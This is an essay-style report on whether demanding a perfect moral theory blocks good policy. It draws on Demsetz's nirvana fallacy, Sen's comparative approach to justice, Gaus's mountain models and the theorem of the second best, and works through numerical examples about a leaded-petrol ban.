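# Perfectionism and pragmatism in ethics: whether demanding a perfect moral theory makes good policy impossible

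## What is meant by a perfect moral theory and a workable policy

In disputes over moral policy, perfectionism is the demand that a moral theory be complete, and that its holders apply it consistently, before it guides governments or institutions. Pragmatism is the willingness to act on an incomplete principle, or to apply a principle only in part, when that improves matters. Legislators and campaigners usually meet perfectionism as the complaint that they should drop a principle because it has gaps or because they do not live by it themselves. Critics often add that anyone who holds a moral principle thereby condemns the people who reject it.

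Perfectionism and pragmatism both have older and better-known meanings in philosophy than the ones used in this report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) associates perfectionism with theories that define the human good as the development of human nature, and counts Aristotle, Aquinas, Spinoza, Marx and T. H. Green among the perfectionists. In politics, the word also covers the view that the state may promote good ways of living and discourage worthless ones. Neither view requires a flawless theory, and someone who thinks governments should cultivate human excellence can still vote for a small, badly designed arts grant. Pragmatism is also the name of the school of Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who explained the meaning of ideas through their practical consequences. A politician can accept a compromise without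 holding any view about their theory.

### Theory, principle and policy

A moral theory is a systematic account of what makes acts, policies or institutions right or wrong. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A moral principle is a single general claim about what people ought to do, and the same principle may belong to several theories. A policy is a rule or programme that an authority adopts and then has to fund, enforce through officials, and apply to a public that will partly ignore it.

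A minister who wants to ban leaded petrol might start from the principle that nobody may poison children to make driving cheaper. A utilitarian can accept this principle because the harm to the children outweighs the savings. A follower of Kant can accept it because he holds that people have a claim to respect, however large the total benefit of ignoring it. But neither the theories nor the principle imply the ban on their own. The minister also has to know what lead does to children, what refiners could add to petrol instead, and how many garages would cheat. Her policy could fail even if her principle is sound, for example because smugglers keep supplying the old fuel, and it could work well even if she has worded the principle badly.

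### Three things a critic may demand

A critic who calls the minister's moral theory imperfect could mean that it is incomplete, that it has counterexamples, or that the minister and her colleagues do not live up to it.

A moral theory is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. The minister's principle is far from complete. It does not settle what to do about a pollutant that harms only adults, or about a one-in-a-billion risk to a child. Most everyday principles are incomplete in the same way.

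A counterexample is a case in which a theory yields a verdict that people are confident is mistaken. Even a complete theory can have counterexamples, and it has more chances to be wrong because it gives a verdict on every case. Simple utilitarianism is complete in principle, since the option with the highest total welfare is always the right one, but it has drawn some of the most famous counterexamples in ethics, such as the surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. "Do not torture people for fun" has no counterexample that many people would take seriously, but it decides almost no cases. A critic can point out that the minister's principle, read strictly, also rules out exhaust from unleaded fuel, even from fire engines.

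Perfect compliance concerns how people act on a theory, not the theory itself. The minister might still run her own car on leaded fuel, or her ban might cover cars but exempt light aircraft. In the first case she breaks her principle in private life, and in the second her government applies it inconsistently. Neither failure affects whether lead harms children. She can answer the complaint that her principle has gaps by adding to it, but to answer the complaint about her car she would have to replace the car.

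This demand is easy to confuse with an assumption philosophers make in ideal theory, the attempt to describe a perfectly just society. John Rawls, who introduced the term, assumed that everyone follows the rules so that he could work out which rules would be just. He did not require anyone to behave perfectly before proposing a reform.

### The best as the enemy of the good

The stock reply to perfectionism is the proverb that the best is the enemy of the good. Montesquieu wrote around 1726 that the best is the good's mortal enemy, but this was in his *Pensées*, which Volpilhac-Auger describes as a manuscript collection of reflections in three volumes. Editors began to print fragments of it only later in the century, so the saying probably owes little of its fame to him. Voltaire spread it, and he credited a wise Italian. WIST's *Quotations about*, an online collection, cites it in Italian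 from his letter to the Duc de Richelieu of 18 June 1743.

The version people usually cite opens Voltaire's *La Bégueule* (roughly, "The Prude"), a comic verse tale from 1772. Its heroine, Arsène, is young and rich and has an attentive husband, but she despises all of it. Her fairy godmother installs her in an enchanted palace where a hundred dishes appear whenever she is hungry. By the fifth day she cannot stand the place, so she jumps the wall into a desert of bears and panthers. There she meets a coalman who expects something in return for sheltering her for the night. The fairy arrives late and tells her that nothing is more dangerous than leaving the good to be better off.

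Lohr (2023), in *Is the Perfect Really the Enemy of the Good?*, objects to how people use Voltaire's line that the perfect is the enemy of the good. She had heard several speakers at statistics talks use it to defend data that were merely convenient to collect. She points out that Voltaire immediately lists exceptions. He says people can still improve in prudence, goodness of soul, talents and knowledge, and tells them to seek the best in these. Lohr, a statistician, is interested in knowledge. Goodness of soul is the important exception for moral policy, because it means that Voltaire exempted moral improvement from his own proverb.

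Voltaire's tale also doesn't match the situation of a reformer who accepts a partial ban on leaded petrol. Arsène's mistake is to give up a good thing she has, and Voltaire's advice is to stay put and look after it. The reformer wants to leave the present state of affairs and is willing to do so by a small step. The tale is at least as awkward for her as for the perfectionist, since "le mieux" can equally mean "the better". The proverb therefore gives pragmatism a good phrase but hardly any argument, and people can misuse it as a debating tactic against anyone who asks for more.

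By 1945 the word "perfectionism" had the political sense. Franklin Roosevelt used it in his *Annual Message to Congress* (1945). In the passage that WIST reproduces, he names perfectionism alongside isolationism, imperialism and power politics as a possible obstacle to peace. He argues that America's retreat after the previous war began with attacks on "the alleged imperfections of the peace", not on international cooperation as such. Roosevelt was promoting his own post-war settlement, so this is more advocacy than history. His reasoning is that critics had compared the peace with a perfect one, when they should have compared it with what would follow if they rejected it.

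### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) described that mistake more precisely by distinguishing two ways of judging an institution. In what he called the nirvana approach, the analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal norm and concludes from any gap that the arrangement is inefficient. In the comparative institution approach, the analyst compares it with other arrangements that could really exist.

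In the passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021) quotes, Demsetz allows the comparative analyst to use an ideal as a standard. The nirvana approach is to reject the existing arrangement because it falls short of the ideal. An analyst using the comparative approach instead measures how far every practical alternative is from the ideal and picks the closest. This requires measuring at least two arrangements, and it assumes that distance from the ideal is a good guide to how bad an arrangement is.

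Demsetz was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention. Arrow inferred that the best allocation of resources would require the government or some other agency outside the profit system to finance research. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) discusses the dispute in terms of the three fallacies that Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encourages.

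He called the first "the grass is always greener". Arrow had found flaws in the market, but those flaws alone don't show whether a government would do better. The Fraser Institute chapter compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other without watching them skate.

The free lunch fallacy is to overlook costs. Arrow noted that the economy lacks markets in "commodity-options", contracts under which a seller delivers goods only if a specified event occurs. Inventors could use them to pass their risk to people more willing to bear it. Demsetz argued that if running those markets costs more than the gain from shifting the risk, their absence is no more wasteful than leaving iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig up.

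The third fallacy Demsetz identifies is "people could be different". People with insurance take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers therefore leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz treated moral hazard as a cost of insurance like any other. Anyone who calls the incomplete coverage inefficient is comparing it with a world in which people are just as careful when someone else will pay.

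The logic favours neither markets nor governments, since a flaw in one does not show that the other would do better. Demsetz did go on to compare them, remarking that civil servants also dislike risk and that politicians fear losing office. A chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further than he did by describing the missing commodity-options as a market success. Demsetz had only supposed that their costs exceed their benefits, and testing that requires measuring both. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz made the same mistake in a 1967 article on property rights, where he professed to compare institutions but analysed only one. Neither case invalidates the distinction, but both suggest that it is hard to follow in practice.

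Economists now mostly use the term "nirvana fallacy", which has spread to any argument that dismisses a real option because it falls short of an imagined ideal. An example is the claim that seat belts are pointless because people will still die in crashes.

Demsetz, writing about economics, took people's tastes and habits as given. A moral philosopher need not, because ethics is partly about how people should be different. Many drivers would happily go on burning leaded petrol, but that does not make it right. A minister commits the nirvana fallacy when she designs a policy that would work only if the public already followed her moral principle.

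### The three arguments

The perfectionist's case, in its barest form, runs as follows.

1. Only a perfect moral theory can justify a policy on moral grounds.
2. Nobody has a perfect moral theory.
3. So nobody can justify a policy on moral grounds.

Few philosophers would dispute the second premise, whether "perfect" means complete, free of counterexamples or fully obeyed, so the argument depends on the first. People who use the argument tend to leave that premise unstated, and some also change the meaning of "perfect" halfway through, starting with the minister's car and concluding that her principle is false.

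The pragmatist replies:

1. When people cannot apply a principle perfectly, they must either apply it imperfectly or reject it.
2. Imperfect application leads to better results than rejection.
3. People who make policy should take the better of the options open to them.
4. So they should apply the principle imperfectly.

This argument depends mainly on the second premise. The premise may be obviously true of one policy, but as a general rule it is a bold claim about how the world works, because it means that doing part of what a principle requires always does some good, even without the rest. It also presupposes that people can recognise the better result while their theory is still unfinished, which is the central claim in the economist Amartya Sen's case against ideal theory.

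The charge that moral disagreement amounts to condemnation is a separate argument, aimed at the person who holds the principle.

1. Whoever holds a moral principle judges that acts against it are wrong.
2. To judge an act wrong is to condemn the people who do it or defend it.
3. So whoever holds a moral principle condemns everyone who disagrees with it.

This one depends on the second premise, which conflates several things. Judging an act wrong means holding a belief about it, whereas condemning it means expressing disapproval. Acting wrongly is also not enough to make a person deserve blame. A driver who had never heard that lead was harmful may have done harm every time they filled up without deserving any blame. Some of the minister's opponents may want to protect children as much as she does, but think that a tax on leaded petrol would do it sooner.

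## Whether one must know the best policy to recognise a better one

The pragmatist assumes that people can tell which of two policies is better while their moral theory is unfinished. John Rawls seems at first to have denied this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he worked out the principles of a perfectly just society and gave only a few pages to what people should do when others act unjustly. He began with the ideal because he thought ideal theory was "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of the more pressing problems (quoted in Valentini, *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*). He later added that until philosophers have identified the ideal, at least in outline, the study of actual injustice "lacks an objective, an aim".

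He was using the ideal for two purposes, which Wiens (2014) separates. Reformers can use it as a target, to decide where society should end up, or as a benchmark, to rank the reforms available today. It could serve either purpose without the other, since a reformer may know where society should end up and still not know which of two bills is more just.

Rawls recommended that philosophers work out what a perfectly just society would be before they study how to deal with injustice. Perfectionists apply that order to legislators, but Rawls never asked legislators to wait for a finished theory. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any theory of justice has to fit, so he was sure of some comparisons before he had a theory.

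### Sen's paintings and mountains

Sen (2008) argued that philosophers don't need to work in that order either. He made the argument in *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave a year before publishing his book of the same title. The lecture was in memory of Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who launched the United Nations' *Human Development Reports*.

Sen called theories of the perfectly just society "transcendental" and doubted that they could help with the choices people like Haq had to make. At the time, more than 40 million Americans had no medical insurance. Sen asked his audience to compare that United States with one in which everyone was insured but every other problem remained. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust would class both as unjust, although hardly anyone would call them equally unjust. Such a theory would also have been little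 use to Adam Smith or Mary Wollstonecraft when they opposed slavery, because a world without slavery would still have been unjust in other ways.

Sen's best-known examples are meant to show that comparison doesn't require an ideal. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without first identifying the perfect picture. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

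He also argued that knowing what perfect justice is doesn't by itself let people rank real societies by their distance from it, because societies can depart from an ideal in several directions at once. Suppose one government jails newspaper editors and another bans the services of a minority religion. Both violate liberties that Rawls's ideal protects. To judge which government is further from the ideal, somebody has to weigh one violation against the other, and a description of a society with neither violation doesn't supply the weights. Demsetz's comparative approach has the same difficulty, because it also relies on distance from an ideal.

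Sen accepted a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Voters might agree that plan A is better than plans B and C but never settle which of B and C is worse, because they lack information or care about different things. A government choosing between A and B can still choose correctly. A series of such comparisons also doesn't have to identify a best option, since two plans might each be better than everything else on the list while nobody can rank them against each other. Sen pointed out that a best option is guaranteed only if the ranking covers every pair in a finite list and is transitive, meaning that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

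The mountain analogy makes political comparison look easier than it is, because justice has no unit of measurement like the metre. The insurance example also avoids this difficulty, because Sen's two Americas differ in only one respect. A real insurance bill would cost money that could have gone to schools, and a legislator would have to compare the two uses.

### Comparisons too hard for intuition

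Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, accepts that nobody needs a picture of perfect justice to see that arbitrary arrest is unjust, but she replies that nobody needs a theory of any kind to see it. If Sen's easy cases showed that theories of perfect justice are unnecessary, they would show the same of every theory of justice. People already hold these judgements and use them to test theories. They turn to theory when their judgements are shaky or conflict with other people's. For example, they may be unsure whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is worse than one that leaves some of them destitute, or whether a country with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime.

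Valentini also thinks that Sen misreads Rawls by portraying him as the designer of one perfect set of institutions. Rawls proposed principles that different societies need different institutions to satisfy: equal basic liberties for everyone, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off. Affirmative action, for example, may be necessary for fair opportunity in a racist society but violate it in a society without prejudice. Because Rawls put the principles in strict order of priority, they can also be used to rank some imperfect societies. A society that violates basic liberties is more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal the second society's incomes are.

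This is a fair correction, but the ranking comes from the order of priority among Rawls's principles. Someone could accept that liberty comes before income without ever imagining a society that satisfied all of those principles. Valentini also concedes that the theory doesn't specify how to trade one basic liberty against another, which is the sort of case Sen had in mind.

Her case for the ideal is stronger on the question of when to stop reforming. A utilitarian can always ask for more welfare, but on a theory like Rawls's, justice has an upper limit, and a government that has reached it should leave its institutions alone. A government needs to know where that limit is to tell whether it has reached it, though none has reached it yet.

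Robeyns (2010) takes a middle position in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*. She agrees with Sen that an ideal does not give enough guidance and that philosophers spend too much time on it, but thinks reformers still need one. She asks readers to compare two welfare states. The first has low taxes, plenty of badly paid jobs and little protection for the workers in them. The second has high taxes, a decent minimum wage and unemployment benefits. As a result, few of its workers are poor, but many more people are out of work for years. Choosing between them means deciding whether poverty is worse than being trapped in unemployment, and Robeyns observes that people who argue about this appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity.

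Reformers do need principles of justice, but a principle is much less than a picture of a perfect society. Robeyns counts any principle that states a condition of full justice as transcendental, and she allows that there may be several such principles and that they may be vague and disputed. If reformers need only principles like these, the perfectionist who demands a complete theory is asking for far more than they need.

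Robeyns has a better argument about people who deny that an injustice exists. After decades of feminist reform, many citizens of liberal countries believe that men and women are now fully equal. Robeyns thinks a critic can answer them only by saying what full equality is and showing that their country falls short of it. Sen could reply that the critic only has to point to one feasible improvement, since whatever can be improved is not yet perfect. But the citizens would probably deny that the change was an improvement, and the critic would then need a principle to show that it was.

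Richard Arneson objected that Sen's project requires him to produce a complete moral theory of his own. Arneson agreed that Rawls's theory is a poor practical guide, but he blamed its rigid priorities rather than its focus on the ideal. He suggested act consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, as a promising replacement because it can both identify the best option and rank the rest. Sen did not promise to settle every comparison, and he expected some gaps to be permanent. This weakens the objection, but it also means that his approach will sometimes give legislators no guidance on a bill.

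### The nearest slope

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons argues against Sen using Sen's own mountain analogy. Knowing which of two lesser peaks is higher, he writes in a passage that Valentini quotes, "matters conclusively only if they are both on equally feasible paths" to the highest one. A climber who always takes the nearest upward slope may end up on a foothill. Simmons holds that a policy for moving towards justice must be morally permissible and likely to succeed, and that reformers cannot say what success is until they know what full justice is.

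Robeyns illustrates the same worry with numbers. On a scale where a fully just society scores 100, a country at 50 can move to 70 or to 55. Moving to 70 looks better, but from there the country can get no further than 80, whereas from 55 it can reach 95. Anyone who compares only the next step will choose 70 and lose the chance to reach 95.

The example is a good argument against short-sightedness but a weaker one for ideal theory, because no road leads to 100 and the advice would be the same if nobody knew what a fully just society looked like. The reformer needs to know where each road goes and that 95 is better than 80. Sen recommends this kind of comparison between imperfect societies.

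Gerald Gaus accepted that the two aims can conflict but drew a less hopeful conclusion. Gaus (2018) describes a mountain model in which height represents justice and horizontal position represents similarity to the ideal. As a society moves closer to the ideal, it may become more just for a while, then less just before it improves again. Institutions help and hinder each other in so many combinations that the terrain is rugged, with many lesser peaks. Gaus also thought that people understand societies like their own reasonably well but can mostly only guess about distant ones. They therefore face what he called The Choice, between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" (quoted in the *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, 2017) and an ideal that they are less likely to reach and may have misidentified.

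In an essay published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the writer describes once believing that a just society would have no state, and using that ideal as a guide to everyday politics. The writer now advises anyone who wants to accept clear moral losses for the sake of a distant ideal to be very certain of the ideal, and adds that they are probably wrong about it anyway.

Many reforms do not involve The Choice between improving society now and pursuing the ideal. If every step towards the ideal makes society better, a reformer can do both at once. Taking lead out of petrol, for example, is a step towards almost anyone's idea of a just society. The difficulty begins when the next step towards the ideal would make society worse.

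### Five arrangements in a row

Suppose a country can choose among five social arrangements in a row, and can move only from one to its neighbour. In order, they score 4, 6, 5, 3 and 9 for justice, and the country starts at the first. In the fourth, the country might have closed its old pension scheme but be unable to pay for the new one yet.

A reformer who accepts only improvements moves to the 6 and stops, because the 5 is worse. This is a considerable improvement, and to make it she needs to know only that the 6 is better than the 4 and that the 5 is worse than the 6. She doesn't need to know the scores, or that the 9 exists.

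To decide whether to cross the 3, she needs to know how large the differences in value are and how long each stage will last. A ranking, even a complete one, isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the 9 is better by enough to make up for the 5 and the 3.

Suppose the country spends ten years at the 5 and ten at the 3. Compared with staying at the 6, it loses one point in the first decade and three in the second, or four in all. It then gains three points for each decade at the 9. If the reformer is certain of reaching the 9, the gains make up for the losses after a little over thirteen years there.

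She will not be certain. Let *p* be the probability that the country gets from the 3 to the 9, and let *N* be the number of decades after the 3 that she takes into account. If failure leaves the country stuck at the 3, it loses three points in each of those decades. The crossing is then worthwhile on average only if

3*Np* − 3*N*(1 − *p*) − 4 > 0, which means *p* > 1/2 + 2/(3*N*).

Now suppose that the country can retreat. If the way to the 9 turns out to be closed, it spends another decade at the 5 and returns to the 6, so failure costs five points in total. The condition becomes

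*p*(3*N* − 4) − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 5/(3*N* + 1).

| Years counted after the 3 | Chance of success needed if there is no way back | Chance of success needed if the country can retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 71% |
| 40 | 67% | 38% |
| 100 | 57% | 16% |

Over a century, being able to reverse a reform lowers the chance of success needed to justify trying it from better than even to about one in six. A reformer who is unsure about the 9 may therefore do more good by making sure the change can be reversed, for instance by trying it in one region first, than by refining her idea of the end result.

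She could also reach the last arrangement and find that it scores below 9. Even if she is sure to arrive, it has to score more than 8 to make up for the losses of the crossing within twenty years, or more than 6.4 within a hundred, which leaves room for error over the longer period. But she chose this arrangement because it looked best, and the option that looks best is often the one people have most overestimated. If another country already lives under it, she can study it there. Otherwise she is relying on the kind of judgement about distant arrangements that Gaus distrusted.

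The sums also let gains to some people offset losses to others. Those who live through the 3 may die before anyone enjoys the 9. A utilitarian might accept this, but it would be wrong under many other moral theories if the 3 involved, say, imprisonment without trial. Valentini likewise argues that it can be wrong to reach a just society sooner through a civil war that causes much death and suffering.

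The reformer needs to know that a score of 9 is better than 6, by how much, and how likely she is to reach it, but she doesn't need to know whether 9 is the highest score a society can have.

### How often reformers get stuck

It is easy to choose five numbers that trap a reformer, so *Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens 2026) uses a computer simulation to study how common such traps are. Each square on a 33-by-33 grid represents a possible society, with similar societies next to each other, and the computer scatters between one and nineteen peaks of value across the grid. Problem-solvers look at the eight neighbouring squares, move to the best, and stop when none is better than their own. Ideal-seekers know where the highest peak is. They look at the three neighbouring squares closest to that peak and move to the best of those, even if it is worse than their own.

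In 1.25 million runs of each kind, every ideal-seeker reached the highest peak, but only 35% of the problem-solvers did. Including those who succeeded, the problem-solvers stopped on average at 73% of the ideal's value. On the way to the peak, 17% of the ideal-seekers' steps lowered their society's value, and they spent 12% of the journey below where they had started. If each step takes a generation, about one generation in six deliberately makes its society worse. The two groups' societies had almost the same average value over the whole journey.

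Hankins and colleagues then removed between 3% and 39% of the squares at random, to represent societies that cannot exist in practice. After this change, 67% of the ideal-seekers reached the top, compared with 31% of the problem-solvers. The ideal-seekers' rate fell to 39% when about a third of the squares were missing. Ideal-seekers who failed also ended lower, at 37% of the ideal's value on average, compared with 56% for problem-solvers who failed. About 6% of all ideal-seekers finished below their starting point, which never happens to a problem-solver.

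These figures describe random landscapes, and nobody knows whether real politics resembles them. The model also favours ideal-seekers by assuming they know exactly where the ideal is. A reformer who was sure of its location but wrong would do worse. Hankins and colleagues do not say which strategy is better, and the choice depends partly on how much risk a society should take with its members' lives.

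The mountain metaphor may mislead. Wiens (2017), commenting on Gaus, warned against letting one metaphor define a whole subject. Someone who thinks of public health as a thermostat, with vaccination rising and falling in response to disease, will overlook budgets and local culture. Mountains stay where they are while people climb them, and the squares in the simulation keep their values, but a political reform can change what people want next. A ban on leaded petrol might make drivers readier to accept limits on exhaust, or annoy them so much that they vote against the next ban.

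### What an ideal adds

Even a reformer with a long view may not need ideal theory. Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, assumes that her target should be the best society that is feasible in the long run. Ideal theorists look for the best society under favourable assumptions, such as that nearly everyone obeys just laws. The two societies may share the same principles, but the only way to find out is to work out the best feasible society directly. Once somebody has done that, the reformer no longer needs the ideal to find her target. If the ideal is infeasible, she might aim for the feasible society most like it, but she would still have to work out the best feasible society to know whether she had chosen the right one.

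Wiens makes a similar argument about benchmarks. How much freedom people should give up for equality depends on how unequal they are. Restrictions that make sense amid vast inequality could be wrong among rough equals, so the right balance for an ideal society may be wrong for ours. To find out whether it is, people have to study the balance in their own circumstances, and once they have done that, they no longer need the ideal as a benchmark.

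He rebuilt this argument after Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticized an earlier version, and he accepts most of their criticisms. He grants that thinking about ideal societies could clarify concepts such as freedom, and that aiming at an ideal might inspire people to achieve more, though someone would have to show that it does. His argument is convincing against ideals that ignore feasibility, but it doesn't make the best feasible society any easier to find, and the reformer at the 6 may have neither kind of map.

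Like Sen, Michael Huemer holds that people can recognise an improvement in justice without having a perfect society in mind. He also trusts reasoning about particular cases more than reasoning from general principles. On this view, a legislator facing one of Valentini's hard comparisons should look for similar cases with clear verdicts, much as a judge looks for precedents. This will help with some of these comparisons, but in the debate over the death penalty, people also disagree about the similar cases.

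### Theories nobody will live up to

A theory can be a poor guide to action and still be true. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) defends theories of justice that no society is ever likely to satisfy. He answers the complaint that people will never behave so well with "I never said they would." An act can be very unlikely without being difficult. Estlund's example is that he could easily dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, though the chance that he will is close to zero. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but denies that this excuses anyone from doing the improbable. Probably no one gets through life without telling a wrongful lie, but nobody proposes to drop the rule against lying for that reason.

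The minister can use this to answer a critic who says her principle must be wrong because drivers will cheat, since the fault would lie with the drivers. But Estlund does not support the perfectionist who wants to delay policy until people are better. He wants both an aspirational theory, as he calls it, of what people ought to do and a concessive theory of what they should do given that they won't do all of it.

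He borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to review a manuscript, but knows that if he accepts the job he will finish it very late, if at all. The professor ought to accept and write the review, but since he will not write it, he ought to decline. Similarly, a surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, but should not make the incision if he is not going to sew it up.

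Estlund therefore warns that copying an ideal one piece at a time can do harm. A society of impartial people might do best without some of the institutions that compensate victims of injustice, because those institutions can encourage people to think of themselves as victims. Abolishing them in a society full of injustice could be a disaster, even though it would make the society resemble the ideal in one more respect. Economists call this general difficulty the problem of the second best.

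The minister's ban has the same structure. She ought to ban leaded petrol and hire inspectors to enforce the ban. If the treasury will never pay for inspectors, the case for passing the ban depends on what it would do without enforcement. She will not learn that by studying a society in which everyone obeys the law.

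## When half a measure is worse than none

The pragmatist's argument depends on the premise that applying a principle imperfectly leads to better results than rejecting it. The minister's ban without inspectors casts doubt on this, since honest garages might lose their customers to garages that cheat. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved more broadly that when a society cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best it can do.

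### The theorem of the second best

Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about markets. Economists had shown that perfectly competitive markets lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. But no real economy is perfectly competitive, and it can be a mistake for governments to make each market as competitive as they can. Wiens (2019) reconstructs the proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*.

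Let *F* be the welfare that people get from *n* goods, and let *G* = 0 represent the limit on what the economy can produce. Write *F*ᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good *i*, and *G*ᵢ for what that little more uses up. At the best outcome, every good *i* satisfies

*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ,

where good *n* serves as the unit of exchange. In words, the rate at which people would willingly swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If people would give up two loaves for a chair, and making the chair costs the economy only one loaf, it should make more chairs.

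Suppose that something, such as a monopoly, keeps good 1 from meeting its condition, so that *F*₁ / *F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁ / *G*ₙ, where *k* is not 1. A planner then has to maximize welfare under this constraint, which adds extra terms to the conditions for all the other goods. These terms appear because producing more of another good can change how much people want good 1, or what it costs to make, and so can ease or worsen the distortion. They cancel out only in special cases. Otherwise, as Lipsey and Lancaster put it, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

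### A polluting monopoly

Suppose that a single refiner supplies a country with leaded petrol, and that drivers have no other fuel. They will buy *Q* units at a price of *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs the refiner 20 to make and does 50 of damage to other people's health, so it costs society 70. The petrol is worth 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 to drivers, and total welfare is therefore

*W* = 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 − 70*Q* = 30*Q* − *Q*²/2.

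This reaches its maximum of 450 when *Q* is 30. The country can reach that maximum by meeting two conditions. The refiner must charge no more than each unit costs it, which competition would ensure, and that cost must include the damage, which a tax of 50 would ensure.

- **No reform.** The refiner's profit is (100 − *Q* − 20)*Q*, or 80*Q* − *Q*². It is highest at *Q* = 40, with a price of 60. Welfare is 1,200 − 800 = 400.
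- **Competition without the tax.** Rivals push the price down to 20 and drivers buy 80 units. Welfare is 2,400 − 3,200 = −800.
- **The tax without competition.** Each unit now costs the refiner 70, so its profit is 30*Q* − *Q*². It sells 15 units at a price of 85. Welfare is 450 − 112.5 = 337.5.
- **Both reforms.** The price is 70 and drivers buy 30 units. Welfare is 900 − 450 = 450.

| | Drivers' gain | Refiners' profit | Tax revenue | Damage | Total welfare |
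|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Competition only | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | −800 |
| Tax only | 112.5 | 225 | 750 | 750 | 337.5 |
| Both | 450 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 450 |

The best policy combines both reforms, but either one alone makes the country worse off. The monopolist overcharges, but its high price also limits how much petrol people burn, so competition without the tax leads them to burn more. The full tax, added to the monopolist's mark-up, cuts sales too far. If the government cannot break up the monopoly, the best tax is 20, at which the refiner chooses to sell 30 units. Any tax above 40 is worse than none.

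The result depends on how much damage each unit does. Call this damage *d*, with *d* no more than 80, and let the tax equal *d*. Competition without the tax changes welfare by 800 − 40*d*, which is a gain if *d* is below 20. The tax without competition changes welfare by *d*(3*d*/8 − 20), which is a gain if *d* is above about 53. If *d* is between 20 and about 53, either half of the policy does harm on its own. A minister deciding whether half the policy is worth having should therefore first measure the harm lead does to people.

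### From goods to moral ideals

Many moral philosophers assume that they can work out what people should do in an ideal world and then adjust it modestly for the real one. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, argues that the theorem undermines this assumption. He relies on a weaker version that does not need the economists' assumptions about markets and preferences. In this version, if the best state of affairs is out of reach, the next best need not resemble it in any respect.

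Goodin's example is a buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce and cannot get one. A new silver Toyota has two of the three features, but the buyer would probably rather have a week-old black Jaguar. Goodin also borrows an example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. In Catholic teaching, as Margalit describes it, the ideal is for a woman to become a nun, and the second best is to become a mother, not a nun who is lax about chastity.

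Goodin thinks such cases have two causes. People may consider only some of the things they care about, as the buyer would by choosing the Toyota and forgetting about luxury. Or the things they care about may interact. Education, for instance, helps people stay healthy, and education and health both help them keep a job.

Another of his examples is less convincing. He supposes that the healthiest life involves no tobacco, little alcohol and regular exercise, and says that the second-best life is definitely not one without tobacco, alcohol or exercise. But a patient who can't exercise should still give up smoking. Smoking harms people whether or not they exercise, so this part of the ideal is worth having without the rest.

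The Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) raises a similar doubt about university admissions. In a perfectly just society, race wouldn't affect who gets into a prestigious university. It doesn't follow that an unjust society should ignore race in admissions, because doing so might preserve the effects of injustice in its schools. We can't determine whether it would from the ideal alone, because the answer depends on conditions in those schools.

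These cases concern institutions and policies. Many political theorists have concluded that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem affects only the means to an ideal, not the ideal itself. Wiens disagrees, because the proof applies to maximizing anything. In his version, the goods are freedom, equality and security, *F* is the overall worth of a society, and *G* represents the limits on realizing all three at once. He argues that if a society cannot achieve the ideal balance between two values, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between the others.

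His own numerical example doesn't quite show this. In his model, the ideal balance between freedom and security and the ideal balance between freedom and equality are given by the same equation: freedom equals twice the square of equality times the square of security. A society forced to depart from one balance must therefore depart from the other too, so it can't choose between them.

A simpler model avoids the problem. Suppose a society has 90 units of effort to divide among freedom, equality and security, and its worth is the three amounts multiplied together. The ideal is 30 of each, which gives 27,000. Now suppose it can manage only half as much security as freedom. If it still puts equal effort into freedom and equality, as in the ideal, it gets 36, 36 and 18, which gives 23,328. If it divides its effort unequally between them, it can have 40 of freedom, 30 of equality and 20 of security,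 which gives 24,000. The society does worse by copying the part of the ideal it can still reach, though in this case by less than 3%.

### When the theorem does not bite

Wiens complains that political theorists invoke the theorem whenever a society falls short of an ideal, even though only some shortfalls raise the problem. If the society with 90 units can get no more than 18 units of equality, it should split the other 72 evenly between freedom and security, keeping the ideal balance between them. If security instead takes twice the resources to provide, the society should have half as much of it and leave freedom and equality at 30. Neither adjustment is surprising. On Wiens's account, surprising adjustments arise when the obstacle prevents the right balance between two values.

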